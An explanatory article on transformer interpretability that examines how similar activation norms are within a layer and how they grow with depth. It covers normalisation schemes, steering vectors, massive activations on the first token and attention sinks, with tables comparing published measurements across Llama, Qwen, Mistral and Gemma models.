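# The norms of activations in transformer language models: how similar they are within a layer and how they grow with depth

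## What is the norm of an activation, and what are the two claims about it?

A transformer language model predicts the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that vector at each layer. It uses the final version to make its prediction. The vector that represents one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state, and its norm is its geometric length.

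Research papers repeatedly claim that different tokens' activations have similar norms within a layer, and that norms grow from the first layers to the last. Both claims matter in practice because researchers edit activations while a model runs to change its behaviour, for instance to make its answers more truthful or less toxic. The effect of an edit depends on the activation's norm. Adding a vector of length 5 greatly changes an activation of length 3 but hardly changes one of length 500.

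### One token's path through a model

Most current language models share one layout. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes it for Meta's Llama models, whose design strongly influenced other open models such as Qwen and Mistral. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector stored in a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The number of entries in this vector is the model's width, which stays the same through all the layers.

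From then on the token has a running sum, the residual stream, which starts out equal to the embedding. Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward sublayer then processes each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes both sublayers as "reading" the stream and "writing" back to it by adding a vector. A write is the vector that a sublayer adds, so at any depth the residual stream is the embedding plus all the writes so far.

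The reading step contains a detail on which much of what follows depends. Before a sublayer does its work, the model makes a copy of the stream and rescales the copy to a standard size. The sublayer computes its write from the rescaled copy, and the model adds that write to the original, which keeps its old size. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, put one layer into equations that amount to these two lines, where h is the stream on entering the layer:

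ĥ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h′ = ĥ + FeedForward(Norm(ĥ))

A toy model with four entries per vector shows the arithmetic. Real models have hundreds, and the largest have tens of thousands.

| Step | Vector added | Residual stream afterwards | Norm of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | none | (1, 2, 2, 0) | 3 |
| Attention write | (1, 2, −2, 4), of length 5 | (2, 4, 0, 4) | 6 |
| Feed-forward write | (−1, 5, 3, −1), of length 6 | (1, 9, 3, 3) | 10 |

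The next layer starts from (1, 9, 3, 3) and adds two more writes. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so its final stream is the sum of an embedding and 64 writes. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream again and multiplies the result by an output matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities.

Papers also use the word "activation" for vectors elsewhere in the model, such as the output of a single attention head. The two claims are about activations in the residual stream.

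### Norm, direction and normalisation

The norm ‖h‖ of an activation h is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For (1, 9, 3, 3) this gives √(1 + 81 + 9 + 9) = √100 = 10. Dividing an activation by its norm gives its direction, here (0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3), which always has length 1. The norm and direction together determine the activation.

The norm of a sum of vectors is generally not the sum of their norms. In the table, a stream of norm 3 received a write of norm 5 and came out with norm 6, because the two vectors point only partly in the same direction. A write can also shorten the stream. For example, adding (0, −9, 0, 0) to (1, 9, 3, 3) gives (1, 0, 3, 3), which reduces the norm from 10 to about 4.4. The additive design therefore does not by itself guarantee that norms rise with depth.

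Raw norms also depend on the width d. If every entry has size 1, the norm is √d, which is 64 for a width of 4,096 and about 91 for a width of 8,192. A wider model may therefore have a larger norm only because its activations have more entries. Some work on training, such as *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports the variance of the hidden state instead. When the entries average to zero, the variance across them equals the squared norm divided by d, so doubling the norm quadruples the variance.

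The rescaling step comes in two common forms. The newer and simpler one is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute for the older LayerNorm. It divides the vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry:

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = ‖h‖ / √d

Here g is the gain, a vector of numbers that the model learns in training, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. With all gains at 1, the output always has norm √d. LayerNorm, from Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, first subtracts the mean of the entries, μ, and then divides by their standard deviation, σ. It also has a learned bias, b:

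LayerNorm(h) = g ⊙ (h − μ) / σ + b

For the activation (1, 9, 3, 3) the root mean square is 10/√4 = 5, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 3. With gains of 1 and no bias, RMSNorm gives (0.2, 1.8, 0.6, 0.6) and LayerNorm gives (−1, 1.67, −0.33, −0.33).

Multiplying the activation by 10 gives (10, 90, 30, 30) and raises its norm from 10 to 100. The root mean square, mean and standard deviation also grow tenfold, to 50, 40 and 30, so the factor of 10 cancels in both formulas and the results do not change. The same is true for any positive factor, and the learned gain and bias do not affect this because they are applied after the division. In code, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, so the results do change very slightly. Both papers prove this invariance to scale. LayerNorm's output also stays the same when a constant is added to every entry. RMSNorm drops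 this second property because Zhang and Sennrich hypothesized that the invariance to scale is what makes LayerNorm useful.

A sublayer therefore receives the direction of an activation but no information about its norm. The same is true of the output matrix, because of the final normalisation. The norm still has an indirect effect, because each write is added to the original stream. A write of length 6 can change the direction of a stream of norm 10 much more than that of a stream of norm 100.

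### Pre-norm, post-norm and sandwich norm

The layout described so far is pre-norm. Two alternatives place the normalisation elsewhere, and the placement decides whether anything in the model limits the norm of the stream. With f standing for either sublayer:

- Pre-norm, h + f(Norm(h)), normalises what a sublayer reads and leaves both its write and the stream alone.
- Post-norm, Norm(h + f(h)), normalises the stream itself after every addition.
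- Sandwich norm, h + Norm(f(Norm(h))), normalises what a sublayer reads and also what it writes, but not the stream.

The original transformer used post-norm. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) showed that pre-norm models train without the slow "warm-up" phase that post-norm models need. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) calls pre-norm the current standard. The name "sandwich" comes from *CogView* (2021), which describes an image-generating transformer whose training overflowed without the extra normalisation. Kim and colleagues call the same scheme Peri-LN and cite Google's Gemma 2 as an example.

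Papers use these labels differently. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) call Gemma's architecture "post-norm", but the Gemma 2 model they tested is a sandwich-norm model by the definitions above. The difference matters here because a post-norm model normalizes the residual stream after each sublayer, while Gemma 2 does not.

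### The two claims

The similarity claim is that different tokens have activations of nearly the same norm within a given layer. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (Pham and Nguyen, 2024), a paper on editing activations, named this property Magnitude Consistency. If so, the activations of a layer lie close to the surface of a sphere centred on zero, and differ between tokens mainly in direction.

Papers differ in which tokens the claim covers. Pham and Nguyen took their activations from the answer tokens. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) states the claim for the last token of each input. Aparin and Gaintseva treat the last prompt token, all prompt tokens and generated tokens as three separate populations. The claim could hold at a layer for one of these sets of tokens but not another, so a reported figure is hard to interpret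 without knowing which tokens were used.

The growth claim compares layers: the typical norm (the mean or median over many tokens) changes with depth and usually rises. *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025) describes this as a general feature of pre-norm models. Csordás and colleagues say growth is expected because sublayers only add to the stream. But that expectation is about typical writes, and a write can also shorten the stream, as in the example above, so only measurement can show whether the norm grows.

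Either claim could hold without the other. In a post-norm model with all gains at 1 and no biases, every activation leaves every layer with norm √d, so the similarity claim holds perfectly and the norms don't grow. With learned gains, the norms can vary. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that normalised vectors then lie on an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, where the norm depends on the direction. Conversely, if three tokens had norms of 1, 10 and 100 in the first layer and each norm increased by 5% per layer, the growth claim would be true throughout the model, but the similarity claim would be false in every layer.

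The usual measure for the similarity claim is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the norms divided by their mean. Suppose five tokens in one layer have norms of 88, 96, 100, 104 and 112. Their mean is 100, and the squared deviations from it (144, 16, 0, 16 and 144) average 64, so the standard deviation is 8. The CV is 8/100, or 8%, which means that norms in this layer typically differ from the average by about 8%.

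The CV is a ratio, so it does not change when all five norms become ten times larger. This makes it useful for comparing layers and models whose norms differ in overall size, but a list of CVs, one per layer, does not show whether the norms grow with depth.

The CV can mislead when it pools norms from different layers. If every token has norm 10 in an early layer and norm 100 in a late one, the CV is zero within each layer but 82% for the two combined, entirely because norms grow between the layers. Dalili and colleagues avoid this by dividing each norm by the mean of its own layer. The CV is also very sensitive to single extreme values. Replacing the 112 in the example with 1,112 raises the CV from 8% to about 135%, although the other four norms are unchanged. Transformers do contain a few tokens with enormous norms, so the CV depends heavily on whether a measurement includes them.

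### Adding a steering vector

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations as it runs to change its behaviour. A common method of making one is to contrast two sets of texts. Aparin and Gaintseva, for example, used 256 pairs of completions, with one completion in each pair showing the quality they wanted and the other its opposite. They averaged the activations for each set, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the difference to length 1 to get a concept direction s. Steering then replaces each activation h with h + αs, where α sets the length of the added vector. They track the effect with a "concept score", the cosine of the angle between an activation and s. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the activation points exactly along s.

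The addition usually changes both the norm and the direction of the activation. Take the activation (1, 9, 3, 3) again and let s be (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). With α = 16, the activation becomes (9, 1, 11, 11), which raises its norm from 10 to 18 and its concept score from −0.1 to 0.83. If the model's output changes, either the new norm or the new direction could be the cause. With α = 2, the result is (2, 8, 4, 4), whose norm is still 10, so only the direction has changed. Adding a vector parallel to the activation changes only the norm.

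How far a given steering vector turns an activation depends on the activation's original norm. Adding the same vector of length 16 to (10, 90, 30, 30), which has the same direction as the first activation and ten times its norm, moves the concept score only from −0.1 to 0.06. The effect depends on the relative strength, which is the length of the added vector divided by the norm of the activation. It is 1.6 in the first case and 0.16 in the second. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets α as a fraction of each activation's norm. With a fixed α that does not scale with the norm, relative strength is about equal for all tokens in a layer if the similarity claim holds, and it shrinks from layer to layer if the growth claim holds.

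## How similar are the norms of tokens in the same layer?

In Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, ordinary tokens in the same layer usually have norms within about 15% of the average, and often much closer. The norms are no longer similar when the first few tokens of a text are included, and in at least one Gemma model they aren't similar even without those tokens.

### The first measurement

Pham and Nguyen measured three 32-layer chat models, Llama2-7B-Chat, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They worked mainly with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions with correct and incorrect answers. They ran each question through the model together with an answer and recorded the norms at every layer. For each layer they drew two box plots, one for correct answers and one for incorrect. A box plot marks the middle half of the values with a box and most of the rest with lines called whiskers.

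The whiskers were close together in every layer of all three models, for both correct and incorrect answers. The gap between them looked even narrower in Llama 3 and Mistral, and Pham and Nguyen took this as a sign that more powerful models are more consistent. They called this consistency universal and argued that any method for editing activations must preserve it.

Two features of the design made the norms look more alike. One is the vertical axis, which shows the base-10 logarithm of the norm, so one unit means a factor of ten. A norm 15% larger than another is only 0.06 units higher. If the typical norm rises from 1 in the first layer to 100 in the last, the axis must cover two units, and a 15% difference takes up 3% of its height. For bell-shaped data with a CV of 8%, the distance between the whiskers would be only about 0.19 units. A reader can use such a plot to rule out twofold differences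 between most tokens, but could hardly tell a CV of 3% from one of 10%, and the paper gives no CVs.

The other feature is that Pham and Nguyen used only the tokens of the answers. They left out the questions because each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so a question's activations are identical whichever answer follows it and cannot help to separate true answers from false ones. But this choice also left out the first token of every text, which in many models has a far larger norm than the rest.

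### Seven models and three sets of tokens

Aparin and Gaintseva calculated the CV itself for seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using ten corpora that included web pages, news, stories, scientific papers, questions, online comments and code. The table gives their results at 75% depth, for example after layer 24 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The main figures are averages over the ten corpora, and the third column gives the lowest and highest values for a single corpus.

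| Model | Last prompt token | Range over corpora | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 4.5–9.1% | 365.3% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 4.7–9.8% | 220.6% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 4.7–9.0% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 5.2–13.2% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 5.0–14.6% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
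| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 4.5–13.4% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 17.5–88.1% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

For the last prompt token, the six Llama and Qwen models all have CVs between 6% and 9%. Size makes little difference, and the smallest Llama has the lowest CV, so these results don't support the idea that more powerful models are more consistent. Chat training also makes little difference for this token. The CV is 8.8% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 8.0% for the chat version.

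The figures for all prompt tokens are more than ten times as large in the same six models, mainly because the pool includes the first token. Aparin and Gaintseva also calculated the CV separately for each position in the prompt, comparing, for example, the tenth token of one text only with the tenth token of the others. In the Llama and Qwen models, that CV leveled off after the first few positions. The pooled figures are therefore a poor measure of how much the norms of two tokens from the middle of a prompt differ.

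Generated tokens matter most for steering, because researchers usually steer a model while it writes. The CV of their norms is 11–16% in the five Llama and Qwen chat models, somewhat higher than for the last prompt token, probably because generated text contains every kind of word while prompts tend to end in similar ways. The average norm in these models is nearly the same at every generated position, so the spread does not come from drift over the course of the answer.

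The base Llama model is the exception, with a CV of 89.6%. Aparin and Gaintseva describe it as less stable when it generates freely, but they do not give a cause. A few extreme values are enough to produce a CV this high, even if most tokens have typical norms.

All these averages leave out differences in typical norm between corpora, because each CV comes from a single corpus. Suppose the norms average 90 in one corpus and 110 in another of the same size, with a CV of 8% in each. The average of the two CVs is 8%, but the CV of the combined data is about 13%. The larger figure applies to a researcher who steers a model on varied inputs.

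### Differences between texts and between layers

The kind of text changes the spread by a factor of two or three. In the Llama and Qwen models, the CV for the last prompt token was 4.5–6.3% on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. Each model had its highest CV, 9–15%, on either OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, or CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles. The difference may come from the last tokens, since most questions end in a question mark, while an excerpt from a web page can end on almost any word. Aparin and Gaintseva did not test this.

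The corpora rank in a different order for Gemma-2-9B-it. Its spread was widest on scientific papers, at 88.1%, compared with 6.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On CNN/DailyMail, where Llama's spread was widest, Gemma's was 21.3%, its second-lowest value. So some property of the text affects Gemma's norms but barely affects those of the other models, and Gemma's spread is not simply a magnified version of theirs.

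The spread also depends on the layer. In the middle layers of the Llama and Qwen models, the CV for the last prompt token is typically 10–15%, and by 75% depth it has fallen to the 6–9% in the table. In all seven models, the CV is lowest after the last block.

Dalili and colleagues made a third set of measurements, layer by layer, on eight models. They recorded the norm of the last token in each of 5,918 question–answer pairs from TruthfulQA. The table gives the lowest and highest CV in the first three layers and in all later layers. Falcon-7B is an older open model, and GPT-OSS-20B is an open mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel feed-forward networks.

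| Model | First three layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.1–8.4% | 0.5–7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2–13.4% | 1.7–8.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.4–12.3% | 3.5–8.1% |
| Falcon-7B | 10.8–16.5% | 2.1–8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.4–2.9% | 1.7–4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1–4.3% | 1.8–3.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.8–11.5% | 5.4–12.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.6–2.9% | 2.2–14.6% |

These values are lower than most of those from Aparin and Gaintseva, partly because all the texts have the same form and every measured token ends an answer. The Llama, Mistral and Falcon models start with a wide spread and reach a narrower one later, but not every model follows this pattern. GPT-OSS-20B starts with one of the narrowest spreads and has a CV of 14.6% in at least one later layer, the highest later-layer value of the eight models.

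### Is Gemma's architecture the cause?

Aparin and Gaintseva attribute Gemma's wide spread to its extra normalisation. They present this as a hypothesis in the main text and as established in the appendix, but they did not test it. Their only Gemma model also differs from the Llama and Qwen models in training data, vocabulary and width, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the normalisation.

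The sandwich norm cannot be enough by itself to produce a CV of 50%. Gemma-2-2B uses the same sandwich norm as Gemma-2-9B-it, but Dalili and colleagues measured a CV of at most 12.8% in any of its layers on TruthfulQA. Aparin and Gaintseva found 51.5% for Gemma-2-9B-it on the same benchmark.

Several differences between the two measurements could account for the gap. The 9B model is larger and has had chat training, and its figure is for the last token of a prompt, while the 2B model's is for the last token of an answer. The choice of token matters in the 9B model, where the CV falls from 52.7% for the last prompt token to 21.1% for generated tokens. Measuring both models on the same tokens would be easy and would settle part of the question.

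It is also unclear why the extra normalisation should widen the spread. If all the gains were 1, every write in a sandwich-norm model would have length √d. Tokens' norms could then differ only because of how their writes line up with one another, so one might expect them to be more alike than in a pre-norm model. The learned gains could reverse this. If training makes the gain very large for a few entries, a write becomes long when much of it falls on those entries, so write lengths can vary widely between tokens. Only an experiment could show whether this happens in Gemma.

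Such an experiment would change the normalisation and keep everything else fixed. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports tests of this kind on Gemma 3, the successor of Gemma 2, but for a different statistic, which it calls effective depth. Gemma 3 also normalises its writes, and effective depth was unusually high in its 12B and 27B versions but not in its 4B version. Removing the normalisation of the writes from the trained models lowered effective depth far below its reference level in all three sizes. But the paper also reports measurements of an untrained model with the same design as the 4B version, and concludes that the design alone does not account for the high values in the large trained models.

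The same distinction would matter for norms. A trained model has adapted to its normalisation, so removing it disrupts the whole residual stream and changes many statistics at once. Training two models that differ only in whether they have the extra normalisation would give cleaner evidence. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* also trained small Gemma 3 variants from scratch, and a study of norm spread could do the same.

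### Systematic differences in newer models

For Qwen3, a newer family than those in the tables, the evidence shows which tokens have larger norms but doesn't include the CV. These models can write out a chain of reasoning before answering ("thinking" mode) or answer directly ("non-thinking" mode). *The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared the norms of generated tokens in the two modes. At layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, near the end of the model, norms were higher in thinking mode throughout the generated text. In Qwen3-4B, the layer averages were also higher in thinking mode, and the gap widened in later layers.

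Zhang and colleagues also found that words that steer an argument, such as "if" and "but", had unusually large norms in late layers. In the last quarter of the layers, the norm correlated with the model's uncertainty about the next token, with rank correlations between 0.52 and 0.67 in three Qwen3 models and one Llama model.

Part of the spread within a layer therefore depends systematically on the kind of text the model is writing and on the token's role. This affects how far a reported CV generalises. For example, a sample of only direct answers would leave out the difference between the two modes and could give a lower CV than a sample with both. Classifiers given only the norm do poorly at detecting the concepts that researchers usually steer, so a systematic difference in norm does not imply that the norm encodes those concepts.

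### Why one team found consistency and the other did not

The two teams' data are compatible for the Llama family, since a spread with a CV of around 10% would look very narrow on Pham and Nguyen's logarithmic plots. Pham and Nguyen based their claim of universality on three models of similar design, none of them a Gemma model, and left out the first token. Aparin and Gaintseva included Gemma and concluded that the similarity of norms depends on the architecture. They also rejected the idea that activations lie approximately on a sphere, because the CV is low only near the end of the Llama and Qwen models and is high through most of Gemma.

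The teams also judged the spread by different standards, and none set a threshold in advance. On a plot of all 32 layers, the differences between tokens in one layer look small next to the differences between layers. Aparin and Gaintseva asked instead whether a researcher could treat the norm as constant, and for that purpose 10–15% seemed too much to ignore. Dalili and colleagues found CVs of about the same size, up to 16.5% in the first three layers and up to 14.6% in later ones, but took their results as support for modelling activations as points on a sphere, where the norm is constant.

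Whether a given spread matters depends on the use. For example, a steering vector of fixed length is stronger relative to a token's activation when that activation has a smaller norm. With a CV of 8%, its relative strength is 1.17 times as great for a token one standard deviation below the mean norm as for a token one standard deviation above it. With Gemma's CV of 52.7%, it is 3.2 times as great. The same vector length therefore has roughly the same effect on both tokens at a CV of 8%, but not at 52.7%.

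### How narrow would chance make the spread?

Random vectors with many independently varying entries have nearly equal norms even if nothing equalises them. The squared norm is a sum of thousands of squared entries, and unusually large and small ones mostly balance out. Whether a CV of 8% is surprisingly high or low therefore depends on the CV that chance alone would give.

A simple model gives that comparison. Suppose the activations in a layer follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. It is always possible to choose d perpendicular axes along which such activations vary independently. Call the variances along these axes λ₁, λ₂, …, λ_d. The squared norm then has

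mean = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d

variance = 2(λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²)

The CV of the squared norm is the square root of this variance divided by the mean. The CV of the norm itself is about half as large, because a 2% change in a squared number corresponds to a 1% change in the number. This gives

CV ≈ 1/√(2k), where k = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

In matrix notation, k = (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. k is an effective number of dimensions: it equals d if all d variances are equal and is much smaller if a few axes have most of the variance.

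With 4,096 equal dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, the formula gives a CV of 1.1%. The measured CVs are several times larger. A CV of 8% corresponds to a k of about 78, and 15% to about 22. By this standard, the norms in a typical layer vary more than they would if the model used all its dimensions equally, so their similarity would not need a special mechanism to explain it.

One dominant axis is enough to make k low. If it has as much variance as the other 4,095 combined, k is only about 4 and the CV rises to roughly a third. If all the variation lies along one axis, the exact CV is about 76%, the maximum for any Gaussian centred on zero. The 88.1% for Gemma on scientific papers and the figures above 100% for all prompt tokens therefore cannot come from such a distribution. They must have another cause, such as a few tokens with extreme norms.

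### The effect of a large shared mean

Real activations are not centred on zero. Different tokens in a layer have a large component in common, and this changes the calculation. Write each activation as m + x, where m is the average activation of the layer and x is the part that differs between tokens. If x is Gaussian, the formula becomes

CV ≈ √(‖m‖²s² + ½ tr Σ²) / (‖m‖² + tr Σ)

where s is the standard deviation of the activations along the direction of m. With m = 0 this reduces to 1/√(2k). When m is much longer than x, it reduces to s/‖m‖, so the effective number of dimensions hardly matters. If the mean has length 100 and activations vary along it with a standard deviation of 8, the CV is 8% however they vary in other directions.

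A shared mean can therefore keep the CV low even when the tokens vary a great deal. In the earlier case, k was about 4 and the CV was roughly a third. If we add a mean whose squared length is three times the total variance, in a direction along which the tokens hardly vary, the CV drops to about 9%, although the tokens differ from one another exactly as much as before. So a measured CV of 8–9% could come from variation spread over about 78 dimensions with no shared mean, or from variation dominated by a single dimension with a large shared mean.

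There is good evidence that the shared component is large. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that a few fixed entries of the residual stream are larger than the others in the vast majority of tokens, often by orders of magnitude. Such entries appeared in every model examined, including the large Qwen3-235B-A22B. One of them can dominate the norm. If one entry of a 4,096-entry activation is 100 and the rest are about 1, that entry supplies 71% of the squared norm. If it has nearly the same value in every token, the norms will be similar almost regardless of the other entries.

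*Steer-to-Detect* (2026), a paper on recognising machine-written text, found that the directions of its text representations cluster around a single average direction, both for human-written and for machine-written texts. It also describes their norms as "tightly concentrated" in GPT-J-6B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four kinds of text. The similar norms are weak evidence about individual tokens, because each vector pools the last 20% of the tokens in a text over the last eight layers. Averaging cancels much of the variation between tokens and keeps what they share, so the pooled vectors would have similar norms even if the tokens did not.

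Subtracting the layer's mean activation from each activation before taking the norm would help separate the two explanations. If the CV of the resulting norms stayed near 8%, the differences between tokens would have to be spread over many dimensions. If it rose to 30% or more, the similarity of the original norms would come mostly from the component that all tokens share.

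## Which tokens have norms far from the rest?

In nearly all pre-norm models that researchers have examined, the first token of a text has a far larger norm than the other tokens in most layers. In some models, an early full stop or line break does too. These norms are large because a few entries of the activation, sometimes only two out of thousands, have extreme values.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, named these values massive activations, using "activation" to mean a single entry and not the whole vector. They found entries up to 100,000 times larger than others. In Llama 2 7B, the extreme values always appeared in the same two of the 4,096 entries, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. These values were largely the same whatever the text.

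### How the extreme values appear and disappear

In a 2026 paper, Sun and colleagues, a separate team, traced these values through the layers. They counted each sublayer as a block, so a 32-layer model has 64 blocks. Odd-numbered blocks are attention and even-numbered blocks are feed-forward networks. After every block, they recorded the three largest entries in the residual stream.

| Model | Blocks | Extreme values appear | Extreme values disappear |
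|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | Block 4 (layer 2) | Block 62 (layer 31) |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | Block 14 (layer 7) | Blocks 70 and 72 (layers 35 and 36) |

Before the early block, the first token's entries are about as large as those of other tokens. The block then writes extreme values to a few of the first token's entries. Later blocks typically write values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same entries, so the residual stream carries the extreme values forward almost unchanged. Near the end of the model, one or more blocks cancel the extreme values by writing values of about the same size but opposite sign.

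For example, if a block adds 1,000 to one entry of an activation with norm 10, the norm becomes about 1,000. Later updates of norm 10 hardly change it. The norm becomes ordinary again only when a late block subtracts about 1,000 from the same entry. In Llama 2 7B, the first token is therefore an outlier at the output of 29 of the 32 layers, but not after the last one.

### Why the first token?

The explanation begins with attention. Each token gives a weight to itself and to every earlier token, and the weights add up to 1. The first token has no earlier tokens, so its weight on itself is always 1. If x is its normalised activation, the attention write is simply

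Attention(x) = W x

where W is a fixed matrix that combines the weights of all the attention heads. The first token goes through the same linear map in every text. A later token receives a mixture of information from the tokens before it, so its attention write depends on the context.

Sun and colleagues found that this fixed map turns the first token's activation toward one particular direction, s. The feed-forward network in the early block greatly amplifies activations that point along s. In Llama-style models this network has the form

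FeedForward(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost zero. Where it leaves its input unchanged, the network multiplies two linear functions of x together, so doubling x quadruples the result. For the few entries k that become extreme, the write is approximately

write_k ≈ λ_k (s · x)² = λ_k d cos²θ

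where θ is the angle between x and s, d is the width and λ_k is an unusually large constant. The second form follows because x has length √d after normalisation. With d = 4,096 and λ_k = 1, a token with cos θ = 0.9 receives a write of about 3,318 in that entry, and a token with cos θ = 0.05 receives about 10. The first token's cosine is 18 times as large, but its write is 324 times as large. All the extreme entries share nearly the same direction s, which explains why they appear together and in fixed proportions.

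If position is the cause, almost any token should have extreme values when it comes first. Sun and colleagues tested this in seven Llama and Qwen models by putting every token in the vocabulary at the first position. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens produced massive activations there, but they rarely did so at later positions. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens produced them at the first position. The exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had hardly changed from their random starting values.

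Full stops and line breaks reach the same state in a different way. Their embeddings line up closely with the learned gains of RMSNorm, so they are unusually long after normalisation. Many early attention heads then make such a token attend mostly to itself, whatever came before it. This puts it in almost the same situation as a first token, and the same linear map turns it toward s. This doesn't by itself explain why only the first full stop or line break has extreme values in Llama 2 7B, since later ones have the same embedding. A later full stop may differ because it attends partly to the earlier one.

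### A dispute about the feed-forward step

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute part of this mechanism, the assumption that SiLU leaves its input unchanged for the first token. They measured the cosine between the vectors before and after SiLU and found 0.97 in Llama 2 7B, but 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.30 in QwQ-32B. They concluded that the assumption approximately holds in only one of their six models.

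Mao and colleagues propose instead that a single entry of the feed-forward network's input triggers the extreme values in its output. In Llama-3.2-1B this is entry 894 of 2,048. In one example its value was 8.8 for the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 for the others. They also fed the network random vectors and swapped the largest value into different entries. The output had extreme values when the largest value was in entry 894, but not when it was in either of two other entries.

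The output still grows quadratically in their account. As the trigger value increases, SiLU passes some of the network's internal units almost unchanged and shuts off others, and the units that remain active still multiply two linear functions together. The disagreement is only about which part of the input matters.

Another experiment gives weaker support for the single trigger. Mao and colleagues overwrote entry 894 for the first token and measured the token's share of attention in the next layer. The share fell from 89% to about 46% when they set the entry to −7.5 or lower, but stayed near 89% at any value above −2.5, including values typical of ordinary tokens. The first token can therefore attract most of the attention without a large positive value in this entry.

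### What happens with other kinds of normalisation?

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention whatever its meaning. The weights of an attention head must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, and the surplus often goes to the first token. Massive activations make this easy because normalising a vector with one or two enormous entries shrinks all the others almost to zero. Every later sublayer therefore receives nearly the same vector for the first token in every text, and attention heads can learn to use it as a default.

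Sun and colleagues tested whether sinks need massive activations by training a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then repeating the training with one design change at a time. One variant used sandwich norm. Another replaced normalisation with DynamicTanh, which squashes each entry separately, so a huge entry does not shrink the others. The last column gives the share of attention heads with a sink.

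| Normalisation | Largest activation | Perplexity | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 3,818 | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| Sandwich norm | 520 | 9.8 | 44.7% |
| Sandwich norm, input normalised only for queries and keys | 92 | 10.0 | 42.0% |
| DynamicTanh | 153 | 10.0 | 61.0% |

Sandwich norm reduced the largest activation by 86%, and DynamicTanh reduced it by 96%. The attention sinks remained, and perplexity was about the same or slightly better. So a model can have attention sinks and predict text equally well without massive activations.

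With gains of 1, no write in the sandwich-norm model can be longer than 64, so an entry would need at least nine writes to reach 520. A pre-norm block can add thousands to an entry in one write. But these figures are for single entries, not norms, and Sun and colleagues do not compare them with the typical entry in each model. A first token with an entry of 520 could still have a much larger norm than the other tokens.

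Other changes affected the largest value even more. Without weight decay, a training rule that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, it rose to 12,275 and perplexity rose to 10.4. When Sun and colleagues trained only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context, the largest value exceeded 42,000 in one run, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. Replacing the feed-forward blocks with extra attention layers reduced the largest value to 637, because the values then had to build up gradually over several layers. Massive activations can therefore arise without the quadratic mechanism, although it is an efficient way to produce them.

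### Do they come from a single layer?

Shi, Wang and colleagues argue in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (May 2026) that massive activations originate in one layer of each model. They located this layer in ten models and attribute the effect to the RMSNorm gains together with the feed-forward network. In Qwen3-4B, the gains just before the network already enlarge the first token's activation much more than those of the other tokens. This adds an earlier step to the account from Sun and colleagues, who fold the gains into the weight matrices.

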